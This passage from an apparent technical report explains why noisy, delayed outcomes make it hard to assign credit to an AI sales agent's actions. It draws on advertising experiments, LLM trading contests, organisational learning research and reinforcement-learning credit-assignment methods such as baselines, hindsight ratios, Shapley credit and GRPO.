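Lewis and Rao measured success by return on investment, which is the profit on the extra sales minus the cost of the advertising, as a percentage of that cost. A return of −100% means the campaign had no effect, and 0% means it broke even. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), reports a median confidence interval over 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an estimated return of 20% could therefore have had a true return anywhere from −30% to 70%.

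They then asked which questions each experiment could have answered with a power of about 91%.

| Difference to detect | Experiments with enough power | How many times larger the median experiment would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| No effect or breaking even | 10 of 25 | 2.4 |
| Breaking even or a 50% return | 3 of 25 | About 9 |
| Breaking even or a 10% return | None | 61 for retailers, 1,241 for financial firms |

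The financial firms did worst because their outcomes are all-or-nothing. Someone either opens an account and probably becomes a valuable customer for years, or brings in no money. Business software sales are more like account openings than clothing sales in this respect.

Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks (one person observed for one week). Their earlier estimate was that distinguishing a return of 15% from one of −5% typically takes hundreds of millions. They caution that the results may not apply to small firms or new products, for which a profitable campaign would raise sales by a larger percentage.

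Better analysis helps only somewhat. Adjusting for each person's past purchases removed up to 40% of the variance in sales, and even removing half would improve precision no more than doubling the sample would. Spending more on each person helped more. When one retailer raised its spending from $0.11 to $0.39 per person between two campaigns, the standard error of its estimated return fell from 57 percentage points to 15. A sales agent could similarly test a very different way of selling instead of a reworded email.

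Waiting longer for results can make the estimate worse. If an advertisement's effect fades, each further week adds the usual variation in sales but little extra effect. Lewis and Rao show that including another week improves the chance of detecting the effect only if that week's expected effect is at least half the average effect of the weeks before. If a campaign raised sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, it would have to raise them by at least 1.75% in the third for that week to help. The same trade-off applies to any delayed outcome measured as a running total, such as a customer's spending over a year.

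In its search advertising experiment, eBay had to compare regions because it could not assign individual searchers to a control group, so shared regional shocks added to the uncertainty. In the early results that Lewis and Rao quote, the advertisements caused an estimated 0.44% of sales, with a confidence interval from −0.77% to 1.66%. The average estimate showed a heavy loss, but the top of the range corresponds to a return of 16%, so even an experiment costing tens of millions of dollars could not quite rule out a profit.

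A sales agent's actions probably have larger effects than an advertisement does. Relative to the variation in outcomes, the one-point effect of a demonstration is about seven times as large as the effect of the successful campaign in Lewis and Rao's main example, so detecting it takes about a fiftieth as many cases. But the median campaign reached more than 500 times as many people in two weeks as the company has leads in a year.

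### Trading contests

Outcomes seem less scarce in financial trading, because an agent can trade all day and see its profit or loss within hours. In late 2025 the AI research lab Nof1 ran a public contest, Alpha Arena, to see how well language models trade. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. Six models got $10,000 each and traded for about two weeks without human help. They could bet on the prices of six cryptocurrencies rising or falling, and borrow to make larger bets. Every two or three minutes, each model received market data and the state of its account, and chose whether to buy, sell or hold.

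ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances of $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. The other four lost heavily, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than half its money.

These results came from thousands of decisions but include far fewer independent outcomes. In one trade, Anthropic's Claude bought bitcoin, then reviewed its position 443 times over nearly 16 hours and decided each time to keep it. Those 443 decisions led to a single profit. Cryptocurrency prices also tend to move together, so a model that holds several coins is often making much the same bet several times.

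Partway through the contest, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Magnus Ross (2025) simulated random trading in the same coins, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades, and found that it matched the leader's profit about 10% of the time. That figure probably makes the leader's result look more unusual than it was, because the leader was the best of six. If six random traders each independently had a 10% chance of doing so well, at least one would do so 47% of the time. By the end of the contest, most of the gains were gone, and Ross judged that no model had done better than random.

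Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck, that one short season had limited statistical power, and that rankings had changed from run to run in its own trials. It was more confident about how the models behaved. For example, Claude rarely bet on prices falling, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini did so much more often. A habit like this is easier to measure than trading skill because it appears directly in the agent's choices, without the noise of the market.

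A follow-up round in November and December 2025 gave each of eight models $10,000 for each of four contests, this time to trade US technology stocks for two weeks. According to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their money. The 32 results were not independent, because every model traded the same few stocks over the same two weeks. The full second season had not begun by late November 2026, according to Sina's review of the contest, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

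The article also cites the blog Flat Circle's comparison of 11 such contests. At least one model made money in every contest, which could easily happen by luck when several compete. The median model made money in only two, which is better evidence of a general weakness than any single ranking. Trading costs may explain part of this weakness. In Nof1's early trials, the models traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains.

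A longer trial in Hong Kong did not settle whether some models trade better than others. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports on ten models that each received $100,000 in April 2026 and traded for six weeks, mainly in currencies. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek. An older version of Qwen had also won Alpha Arena, but if rankings were pure luck, the earlier winner would have about a one-in-ten chance of coming first again. DeepSeek fell from second place in Alpha Arena to last. The school warns against treating six weeks as a definitive measure of long-term ability.

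A trial would have to be far longer to show skill from returns alone. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, an excellent record, with a standard deviation of 20 points from year to year. Detecting this advantage with 80% power would take 7.85 × (20 ÷ 10)², or about 31 years. Developers replace their models much faster than that. Alpha Arena tested GPT-5 in October 2025, and by April 2026 the Hong Kong trial was using GPT-5.4.

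When agents all trade in the same market, adding more of them is not a substitute for observing them longer. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded their users' real money for 21 days, and a second group that traded from June to August 2026, mostly with pretend money. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices. The first group's 7.5 million model calls are plenty for studying how the agents behave. But all 3,505 agents ran on the same model and traded the same 12 tokens during the same three weeks, so much of the luck in their profits was shared.

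Researchers can learn more from each run by subtracting the part of a return that comes from the market as a whole or from broad types of stock. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) did this for ten models and found that these sources explained most of their returns. One model's result from choosing individual stocks was close to zero, and the other nine did measurably worse.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, also repeated runs to see how much results varied by chance. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A single run is therefore weak evidence of which of two models is better if their returns differ by a few points. Across 91 runs of six models, in a rising market, a falling market and a crash, no model showed a significant advantage after subtracting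 market exposure, and the models' choices did no better than random stocks from the same sector. Changes in behaviour were much easier to detect. Adding one rule about holding cash to the prompt cut the share of money agents kept in stocks by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs compared.

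## When does noisy credit slow learning, and when does it reverse it?

Suppose the software company tests one change to its sales agent each year. It applies the change to 1,000 leads chosen at random, handles another 1,000 as before, and keeps the change if the first group signs more often. Half the changes raise the signing rate by 1 percentage point, and the other half lower it by 1. If the company could see the true effects, it would keep only the good changes and gain half a point a year on average. With one year's noisy data, it keeps about 77% of the good changes and 22% of the bad ones, for an average gain of about 0.27 points a year. Noise eliminates nearly half of the possible gain, but a mistake in one year doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely, so the agent keeps improving.

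Persistent errors do more damage. If the company relied on records in which the agent had tried each change mostly on customers who were already likely to buy, selection bias would make every change look good. The company would keep them all, the good and bad changes would cancel out, and the agent would never improve. Some errors also reinforce themselves, because an early misjudgement affects which data the agent later collects.

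### Errors of sign and size

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed two measures of how far a noisy study can mislead. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a statistically significant estimate points in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio, which measures Type M (magnitude) errors, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

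In the company's one-year trial of demonstrations, the true effect is 1 point and the standard error of the estimate is 1.37 points, so the estimate falls below zero about 23% of the time. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 2.7 points from zero, so any significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.7 times the true effect.

| Leads per group | Wrong sign, among all results | Results that reach significance | Wrong sign, among significant results | Exaggeration ratio |
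|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 6% | 25% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 11% | 3% | 3.3 |
| 14,700 | 0.3% | 80% | Almost none | 1.1 |

A company that waits for a statistically significant result before it acts will rarely adopt a harmful change, but it will learn nothing from about nine in ten of its one-year trials. When it does get a significant result, it will expect about three times the benefit it receives. Most learning algorithms adjust the policy after every batch of results, significant or not, so the 23% is more relevant to them than the 3%.

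Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 Americans in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was statistically significant, but other research suggested that even a 1-point difference was implausibly large. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of this size would have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign and would exaggerate the effect about eightfold.

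*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these measures have more limited uses than researchers recognise. It recommends alternatives such as the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would count as significant. In the sales trial, this is the 2.7 points mentioned above, which the company can calculate without guessing the true effect.

### When an agent chooses its own data

Suppose the agent has two ways to open a conversation. Opening with a case study leads to a sale 12% of the time, and opening with a question 10% of the time. The agent tries each on 50 leads, then keeps whichever produced more sales. The question produces more sales about 31% of the time and the same number about 12% of the time, so if the agent breaks ties at random, it keeps the worse opening in about 38% of cases. It then loses about 2 sales for every 100 leads, and it can't discover the mistake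 because it never uses the case study again.

A more flexible agent would keep a running average for each opening and always use the one with the higher average, which corrects some of the mistakes. If the question had a 16% sales rate over its first 50 leads by luck, its average will fall towards 10% as the agent uses it more. But in just over half the cases where the agent chose wrongly, the case study had produced four or fewer sales from its 50 leads. Its average then stays at 8% or lower, so the agent has little reason to go back to it.

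Learners repeat what has worked, so they collect more data on options they overrate than on options they underrate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either. Suppose an option is average, but the first trial makes it look either 1 point better or 1 point worse, with equal probability. If it looks better, the learner tries it again, and the mean of the two trials is 0.5 on average. If it looks worse, the learner stops trying it, and the estimate stays at −1. The final estimate is therefore 0.25 points too low on average, even though each trial was unbiased.

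Denrell and March show that this makes learners avoid risky and new options, even if they don't dislike risk. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that the bias remains when the learner keeps using a disappointing option, but less often. In the example, if the learner ran three more trials after a good start and one more after a bad start, the average estimate would still be −0.125. Denrell also finds that most learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, underestimate an option's value.

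Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias because the learner gives a disappointing option more chances. But Denrell and March point out that the learner also keeps using bad options for longer.

Practice can make the problem worse. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe a competency trap, in which an organisation does well with an inferior procedure, gets better at it through use, and so never gains enough experience with a superior one to make it worth using. A company could create this trap by training its sales agent on successful emails while the agent makes few phone calls. The agent's emails would keep improving, and calls would look like a poor choice even if they would sell more with the same amount of training.

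### Superstitious learning

An organisation can also become confident in a method that has no effect. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning: people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which outcomes. It is most likely when results hardly depend on what anyone does. In a boom almost any routine succeeds, so a company commits itself to whatever it happened to be doing at the start. In a slump nothing works, so the company keeps changing its routines.

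A target can have a similar effect if it quickly follows a company's recent results, because whether the company beats it is then nearly a matter of chance. An agent rewarded for beating last month's sales would have this problem. Levitt and March also warn that frequent small changes tend to produce random drift, because the organisation changes its methods again before it can understand the last change's effects.

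Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, looked for superstitious learning in mergers between US banks. Mergers are rare and complex, and managers often can't tell whether one succeeded, so their confidence may grow faster than their competence. The more successful managers thought their past acquisitions had been, the worse the next one performed. Luck could explain part of this, since results after an unusually good run tend to return to average. Zollo therefore tested whether the relationship became stronger as managers gained experience, and it did. The published version, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, reports the same pattern. The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because confident and experienced managers may also have taken on harder mergers.

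The effect was weaker in banks that systematically wrote down what they had learned. The working paper also found it weaker where past acquisitions had been more varied.

### Slow successes that look like failures

Delay creates its own bias if an agent counts undecided cases as failures. Suppose a sales agent can offer each lead either a small starter contract or a company-wide contract, and both are worth the same to the agent's company. Of the leads offered a starter contract, 10% sign, all within a month. Of those offered a company-wide contract, 15% sign, all in the fifth month. The agent offers each contract to 100 new leads on the first day of every month from January to June, and its company compares the results at the end of June.

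| | Starter contract | Company-wide contract |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures from all leads so far | 60 of 600 (10%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Signatures from leads at least five months old | 20 of 200 (10%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

The better approach appears to be half as good because only the January and February leads have had time to sign. If the company keeps updating its records, another 60 company-wide contracts will arrive by November and correct the estimate. But if it always scores the agent on the last six months of leads, the company-wide contract will keep scoring 5%, even after years of use.

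The simplest remedy is to compare only leads that have had time to decide, so the agent learns from data at least five months old. A company that knows how long decisions usually take can also correct the count sooner. If only a third of eventual buyers have had time to sign, 30 signatures imply 90 eventual buyers, or 15% of the group. But for a new approach, nobody yet knows how long buyers take to decide.

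### Fast actions can get too many updates

Even when every recorded result is final and correct, quick actions can have too much influence on training because they produce more results. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found this problem while training agents to write programs that build predictive models. Some programs finished in under a second and others took far longer. Many copies of the agent worked at once, and the training system updated the policy as results came in, without waiting for the slow programs.

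In this setup, the number of results from an action in a fixed period is roughly proportional to how often the agent chooses it, divided by how long it takes. Suppose the agent chooses two kinds of program equally often. The first takes 1 minute and scores 1 point above the average attempt, while the second takes 10 minutes and scores 2 points above it. For every 30 results from the one-minute program, the system gets 3 from the ten-minute program. If each result updates the policy in proportion to its points above the average, the updates total 30 for the one-minute program and only 6 for the better one.

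Yang and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each update by the action's duration. In the example, the totals become 30 and 60, which matches the programs' scores. On one task, the agent settled on a fast, simple method that scored 0.62 under ordinary training, but reached a slower method that scored 0.67 when updates were weighted by duration. Across their tasks, the best solutions improved by an average of 3.85%.

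Weighting can't help when a slow program exceeds the time limit and returns no result. Weighting also makes the updates noisier, because it gives a few slow results large weights. A sales agent would face a similar bias if it could handle only a fixed number of leads at once and took a new one whenever an old one decided. Approaches that led to quick decisions would then fill most of its training data.

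### Late results with and without labels

Delay is less harmful if the learner can match each late result to its action. Theorists study this with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. They measure the learner's regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier research showing that delay adds only a fixed amount to the regret, related to the average delay, if each result is labeled with its action.

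For example, if an agent splits its leads evenly between the two openings for the first six months, before any results arrive, it uses the worse one on 500 leads and loses about 10 sales. This loss does not grow in later years, but the agent would lose sales again whenever it added a new opening or the market changed.

Pike-Burke and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round and cannot tell which actions they came from. A company that knows its monthly revenue but not which sales followed which emails is in this position. They proved that the extra regret can still be a fixed amount if the learner knows the average delay or an upper limit on that average. When delays have a known maximum, the worst-case regret matches that of the problem in which each delayed reward is labelled with its action.

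Without labels linking rewards to actions, an agent can repeat one action until nearly all the arriving rewards come from it. This is reasonable when each action's average reward stays constant, but not in a market where sales vary with the season. Recording which action each lead received avoids the problem and is probably much easier than trying to recover the information later.

### How people assign delayed credit

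Human supervisors also have to decide which of an agent's actions to change after a bad result. In *Credit Assignment*, Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez ran two experiments in which people moved around a grid looking for a goal and found out only at the end how well they had done. Of the learning models tested, the one that best matched people's behaviour gave every step equal credit, though none matched it fully. People did better at first than models that learn to predict the final reward from each intermediate position, but those models later overtook them, partly because people explored less.

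Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, tested people who took advice from two AI agents. They recruited 30 video game players and analysed the results of 26. Each played six rounds of a naval battle game, lasting up to seven minutes per round, and divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Every minute, a defence agent and an attack agent each recommended how many aircraft to send.

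The timing of the defence mattered most. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence agent recommended sending them immediately and in groups. The timing of the attack had less effect. Yet players who had kept the same defence strategy often switched from an early attack to a late one after a bad round, and did so much less often after a good round (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their strategy and the wrong adviser.

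The evidence for misplaced blame is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The main analysis of attack timing included only players who hadn't changed their defence strategy, so it can't show that players in general preferred to change the attack. In another analysis, players who had followed the defence agent's kind of strategy often changed it after a bad round. Players could also watch the scores during each round, so the feedback was only partly delayed. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from what players did and had not yet analysed the questionnaires about how players judged each adviser. Players did become more defensive after heavy losses (p = 0.043), although the best strategy required holding defenders back.

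### When noise only costs time

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when a language model can still learn from unreliable rewards. They studied training in which the model produces several answers to the same question and the algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Their key quantity is

J = (probability that a good answer earns the reward) − (probability that a bad answer earns it)

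With perfect grading, J is 1. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, lowering J slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy, as long as J stays above zero. At J = 0.5, for instance, learning takes about twice as many steps. At J = 0, the model being trained has nothing to learn from, and below zero, training makes bad answers more common until they take over. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they trained a small model on Python programming with deliberately corrupted rewards.

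In the sales example, if the reward is a signature, leads with a demonstration sign 11% of the time and leads without one sign 10% of the time. J is therefore only 0.01, and learning would take roughly 100 times as many steps as with perfect grading. This estimate is optimistic because it describes only the average direction of learning, and with small batches the random movement around that average can be much larger.

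J can also be negative. In the earlier example where demonstrations put buyers off, selection bias meant that leads given a demonstration still signed more often than those without one (15.6% against 5.9%). If the agent learned from those records, J for withholding demonstrations, the better action, would be about −0.10. Training would then push the agent toward giving demonstrations about ten times as hard as the correct signal would push it toward withholding them.

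The average J can also hide errors that always affect the same cases. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied maths questions whose reference answers were wrong. The model loses the reward for the correct answer every time it sees such a question, so the error does not average out. Earlier research had reported that models could learn almost as well from entirely incorrect answers as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those supposedly incorrect answers were correct. After they removed these, training on the rest gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on correct answers, and did no better than rewarding the model only for correct formatting.

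Accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. When half were wrong, several algorithms designed to cope with noise did about as well as the standard one. Human errors had similar effects. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 database exercises that people had labelled, and models trained on the original version were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

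Learning also requires the agent to keep trying the better action. In Rad and colleagues' model, training cannot reinforce a good answer that the language model never produces. Likewise, training cannot reinforce the case-study opening once the sales agent has dropped it. If the agent keeps using both openings equally often, the noise averages out, but slowly.

| Leads per opening | Chance that the worse opening looks better | Time to collect the leads | Sales lost by using the worse opening |
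|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | Under 3 weeks | 1 |
| 500 | 16% | 6 months | 10 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 2 years | 40 |
| 5,000 | Under 0.1% | 5 years | 100 |

A company might try to save money by using its apparent winner for 90% of leads and the other opening for 10%. It would lose about four sales a year if it has picked the better opening and about 36 if it has picked the worse one. It would then need about 11 years of leads to detect a wrong pick with 80% power, compared with just under four years for an even split.

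## How do learning algorithms divide one outcome among many actions?

The trials described so far changed one action and kept the rest of the agent's behaviour the same. But a sales agent may take dozens of actions before a lead decides whether to buy, and it gets one result for all of them. The simplest learning algorithm gives every action in the episode equal credit. More complex algorithms try to credit each action only with what it contributed, so that the agent can learn from fewer episodes.

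### The policy gradient

Most language-model agents that learn from outcomes use some form of the policy gradient. After each episode, the basic version changes the policy in proportion to

G × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂) + …]

with one term for each step. G is the return, s₁ is the situation at the first step (everything the agent has read so far), and a₁ is the action it took there. π(a₁ | s₁) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The weights of a neural network determine this probability, and ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely.

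When an episode ends in a signed contract, the algorithm makes every action in it more likely, including a clumsy email that nearly lost the sale. The algorithm still learns correctly on average, because a useless action and its alternative lead to equally good results, so neither becomes more likely relative to the other.

Unlike estimates from ordinary sales records, the policy gradient also can't be biased on average by a hidden cause, because the agent draws each action at random with known probabilities given what it has read. This fails if a manager overrides the agent, or if training leaves out text the agent had when it acted. The method also needs results from the current policy. When a sale takes six months, the company has probably changed the agent by the time the result arrives, so it must reweight the old episodes as in off-policy evaluation.

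The main cost of equal credit is noise. Suppose an episode contains T actions, and a coin decides whether the agent takes the better or the worse of two options each time. Let A₁ be +1 if the first action is the better option and −1 if it is the worse one, and likewise for A₂, A₃ and so on. The outcome is

Y = b × (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + …) + outside noise

where b is the effect of each action and the outside noise has variance s². To estimate the first action's effect, multiply the outcome by A₁. Since A₁ × A₁ is always 1,

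A₁Y = b + b × A₁(A₂ + A₃ + …) + A₁ × outside noise

The first term is the effect itself. The other two average zero, but they have variances of (T − 1)b² and s². The average of A₁Y over n episodes is therefore an estimate of b with variance

((T − 1)b² + s²) ÷ n

With 100 actions, b = 1 and s = 10, the other actions add about as much noise as the outside world does. The table gives the number of episodes needed for the effect to be twice the standard error of its estimate.

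| What the algorithm can subtract from the outcome | Variance left per episode | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 + 100 = 199 | About 800 |
| The effects of the other 99 actions | 100 | 400 |
| Those effects and three quarters of the outside noise | 25 | 100 |

The second row assumes that the other effects are already known. A regression that estimates all 100 effects together needs about 500 episodes in total. At this level of precision, about two of the 100 estimates would still have the wrong sign.

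### Baselines and forecasts

Learning algorithms usually reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the return. The standard baseline is V(s), the return the agent can expect from situation s. If 10% of leads sign, a signature counts as +0.9 instead of 1, and a refusal as −0.1 instead of 0. Subtracting V(s) doesn't bias the result, because V(s) doesn't depend on which action the agent takes, so the changes it causes in the action probabilities cancel on average.

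Actor-critic algorithms train a second network, the critic, to forecast the return at every step. They can then credit an action with the change in the forecast:

credit = reward + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

For example, the sales agent might ask a lead whether it has a budget. The forecast starts at 10%. It rises to 24% if the answer shows a ready buyer, which happens 30% of the time, and otherwise falls to 4%. The average forecast after the question is 0.3 × 24 + 0.7 × 4, or 10%, so the question earns no credit on average. This is correct because the question revealed information about the lead without changing the lead.

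This only works if the forecast is accurate. If the critic forecasts 30% for ready buyers instead of the correct 24%, the average forecast after the question is 11.8%. The question, which has no effect, then gets 1.8 points of credit, nearly twice the true effect of a demonstration.

A simple critic is also slow to learn from late results. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that when the only reward comes at the end, the most basic critic passes credit back one step per episode. A result at step 100 therefore takes 100 episodes to reach the first forecast. Practical algorithms pass credit back over many steps at once, but this lets in more of the noise the critic was meant to remove.

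### Hindsight credit

Another family of methods starts from the outcome and works backwards. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed estimating how relevant an action was, given what later happened. The key quantity is

hindsight ratio = probability of the action, given the situation and the outcome ÷ probability of the action, given the situation alone

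If the sales agent offers demonstrations to a random half of its leads, 11% of leads sign with a demonstration and 10% without. Of the leads that sign, 52.4% had a demonstration, compared with 50% of all leads, so the ratio is 52.4 ÷ 50, or 1.048. Multiplying this by the overall signing rate of 10.5% gives 11%, the correct value of offering a demonstration. An action unrelated to the outcome has a ratio of 1 and gets no credit, no matter how close to the sale it happened.

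Hindsight credit assignment is most useful when a decision has a late effect and much else happens in between. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who stays dry in an afternoon shower because they took an umbrella that morning. In the paper's 50-step test, only the first step matters. It changes the final reward by 0.04, while every step before the last brings a random reward of −0.08 or 0.12. An earlier method applied hindsight to later rewards but not to the immediate one. The new version applies it to both and learned much faster. In a simpler problem with a single choice, it cut the variance of the policy gradient from 5.99 to 0.11.

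These two tests gave the algorithms the exact hindsight probabilities. In practice, a network has to learn them and keep relearning them as the policy changes. Ramesh and colleagues also found that ordinary actor-critic methods are still preferable when informative feedback comes soon after the action.

For the software company, learning the ratio is as hard as measuring the effect directly. A year of randomised offers would produce about 210 signatures, and the share that followed a demonstration would have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, which is far too large to distinguish 52.4% from 50%. If the company used its old records instead, selection bias would raise the ratio to about 1.7.

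### Separating skill from luck

A baseline can also use information that arrives after the action. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and wins the game. An ordinary baseline gives the team a 50% chance of winning, so the victory reinforces everything Alice did, including her mistakes. A baseline that takes account of Megan's skill would have put the chance close to 100%, leaving almost no credit for those mistakes.

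Alice can use this information because her own play did not affect how good Megan is. More generally, Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline can use hindsight information without causing bias if that information is independent of the action, given the situation at the time. The credit also has no more variance than it would with the ordinary baseline. Their algorithm trains one network to summarise later events and another to predict the agent's action from that summary. It penalises the first network when its summary helps the second predict the action.

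One test of the counterfactual method used a game with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room and apples in the second, and it gets a reward of 1 in the third if it has the key to open a door. In the hard version, the ten apples are either all worth 1 or all worth 10, so luck can change the total reward by 90. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, and the counterfactual method learned much faster.

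When information about the action leaks into the summary, the baseline predicts the action's own effect, which leaves no credit for the action. The agent then learns to treat every outcome as luck, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness. In another test, weakening the penalty on this leakage made performance much worse. Even with the full penalty, the method did worse than a plain policy gradient when there was very little noise.

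A software company could safely include a rival's bankruptcy in the baseline, because the company's demonstrations did not cause it, but not a second meeting, which a demonstration may have brought about. Penalizing information that predicts the action can also remove useful information. If a manager steers demonstrations towards buyers with budgets, a buyer's budget predicts whether it gets a demonstration, so the penalty would remove the budget from the summary and leave the baseline without the confounder it most needs.

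### Shapley credit

When several actions work together, crediting each one separately can count the same gain twice. The Shapley value, a 1953 formula for sharing a group's winnings, avoids this by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. Li and colleagues apply it to the actions in an episode. They replace some actions with ones sampled from a comparison policy, reuse the original random outcomes wherever the replay matches the original episode, and record how much the return falls.

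A two-step version of the main example shows the arithmetic. The first action chooses between a game of skill and a game of luck. In the game of skill, the right last action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. In the game of luck, a coin flip determines the reward immediately, and the last action has no effect. The comparison policy chooses actions at random. Suppose the agent chose the game of skill, took the right last action and earned 1.

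| Actions redrawn at random | Average return | Fall from the actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| First only | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Last only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Redrawing the first action lowers the expected outcome by 1/4 if it is redrawn before the last action and by nothing if it is redrawn after, so its credit is the average, 1/8. Redrawing the last action lowers the expected outcome by 1/2 if it is redrawn first and by 1/4 if it is redrawn second, so its credit is 3/8. The two credits add up to 1/2, the amount by which this episode beat random play. A policy gradient with a baseline of 1/2 would give each action the full 1/2.

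In the game of luck, the last action gets no credit. The first action gets 1/4 if the coin flip is lucky and −1/4 if it is unlucky, so its credit averages zero. A single lucky win still makes the first action look good, so the method needs many episodes to average out the luck.

Several simpler methods did as well as Li and colleagues' algorithm or better with 100 steps and no added noise. When noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, their algorithm did best, and both the basic policy gradient and PPO, a widely used refinement, failed. In another test, where only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise was larger, their algorithm succeeded in every run, the basic policy gradient in about 58% of runs, and PPO in 5%.

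Much of this advantage comes from reusing the same random outcomes. In one of their examples, the return is 0 or 1 depending on the action, plus 100 if a coin lands heads. Two runs with different actions but the same coin toss differ by exactly 1. With separate tosses, each action would need about 20,000 runs before the difference in average return was twice its standard error.

Replaying luck requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and Li and colleagues also assume that the noise at different steps is independent. A sale meets neither condition, because nobody can reset a buyer and the buyer's hidden budget affects every step. The company could train a simulated buyer on its old records, but the simulator would learn that leads who get demonstrations sign 11.7 percentage points more often, and the Shapley values would repeat that error.

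The credit an action receives also depends on the policy it is compared with. Li and colleagues analysed a 13-step maze in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door. Every step received roughly equal credit when compared with random moves, but the steps after the door received almost none when the comparison was a policy that ignored walls but could already find its way around. Similarly, a sales agent's credit depends on whether the company compares it with a human salesperson, last year's agent or no agent.

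### Credit for each step of a language-model agent

Long tasks have made equal credit a practical problem for language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026, 56 of which propose new ways of assigning credit. In one set-up for repairing software, agents took about 64 turns and processed about 131,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. With equal credit, one bad command in the third turn lowers the probability of dozens of good commands that follow.

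The standard method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, every action in those two gets credit of 1.73 and every action in the other six gets −0.58. GRPO uses a simple average instead of a critic, but it still gives every action in an attempt the same credit.

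Newer methods add credit for individual steps:

- GiGPO finds situations that several attempts reached, such as the same page of a web shop, and compares how the attempts ended after different actions there.
- GraphGPO joins the attempts into a map and credits an action for shortening the best known route to success.
- HCAPO, which Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tells the model how a successful attempt ended and measures how probable each earlier action now seems to it. Actions that score above the attempt's average get extra credit.
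- GraphHCA, from Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, also builds a map, but uses it to estimate the chance of success from each situation.

GraphHCA uses a shortcut to calculate the hindsight ratio. If an action always leads to the same next situation, the ratio for success equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. An action that raises the chance from 30% to 60% has a ratio of 2, and its credit is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.69. An action that lowers the chance from 30% to 15% gets a credit of −0.69, even in an attempt that later succeeds. The calculation adds less than 0.1% to training time.

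Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They used two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

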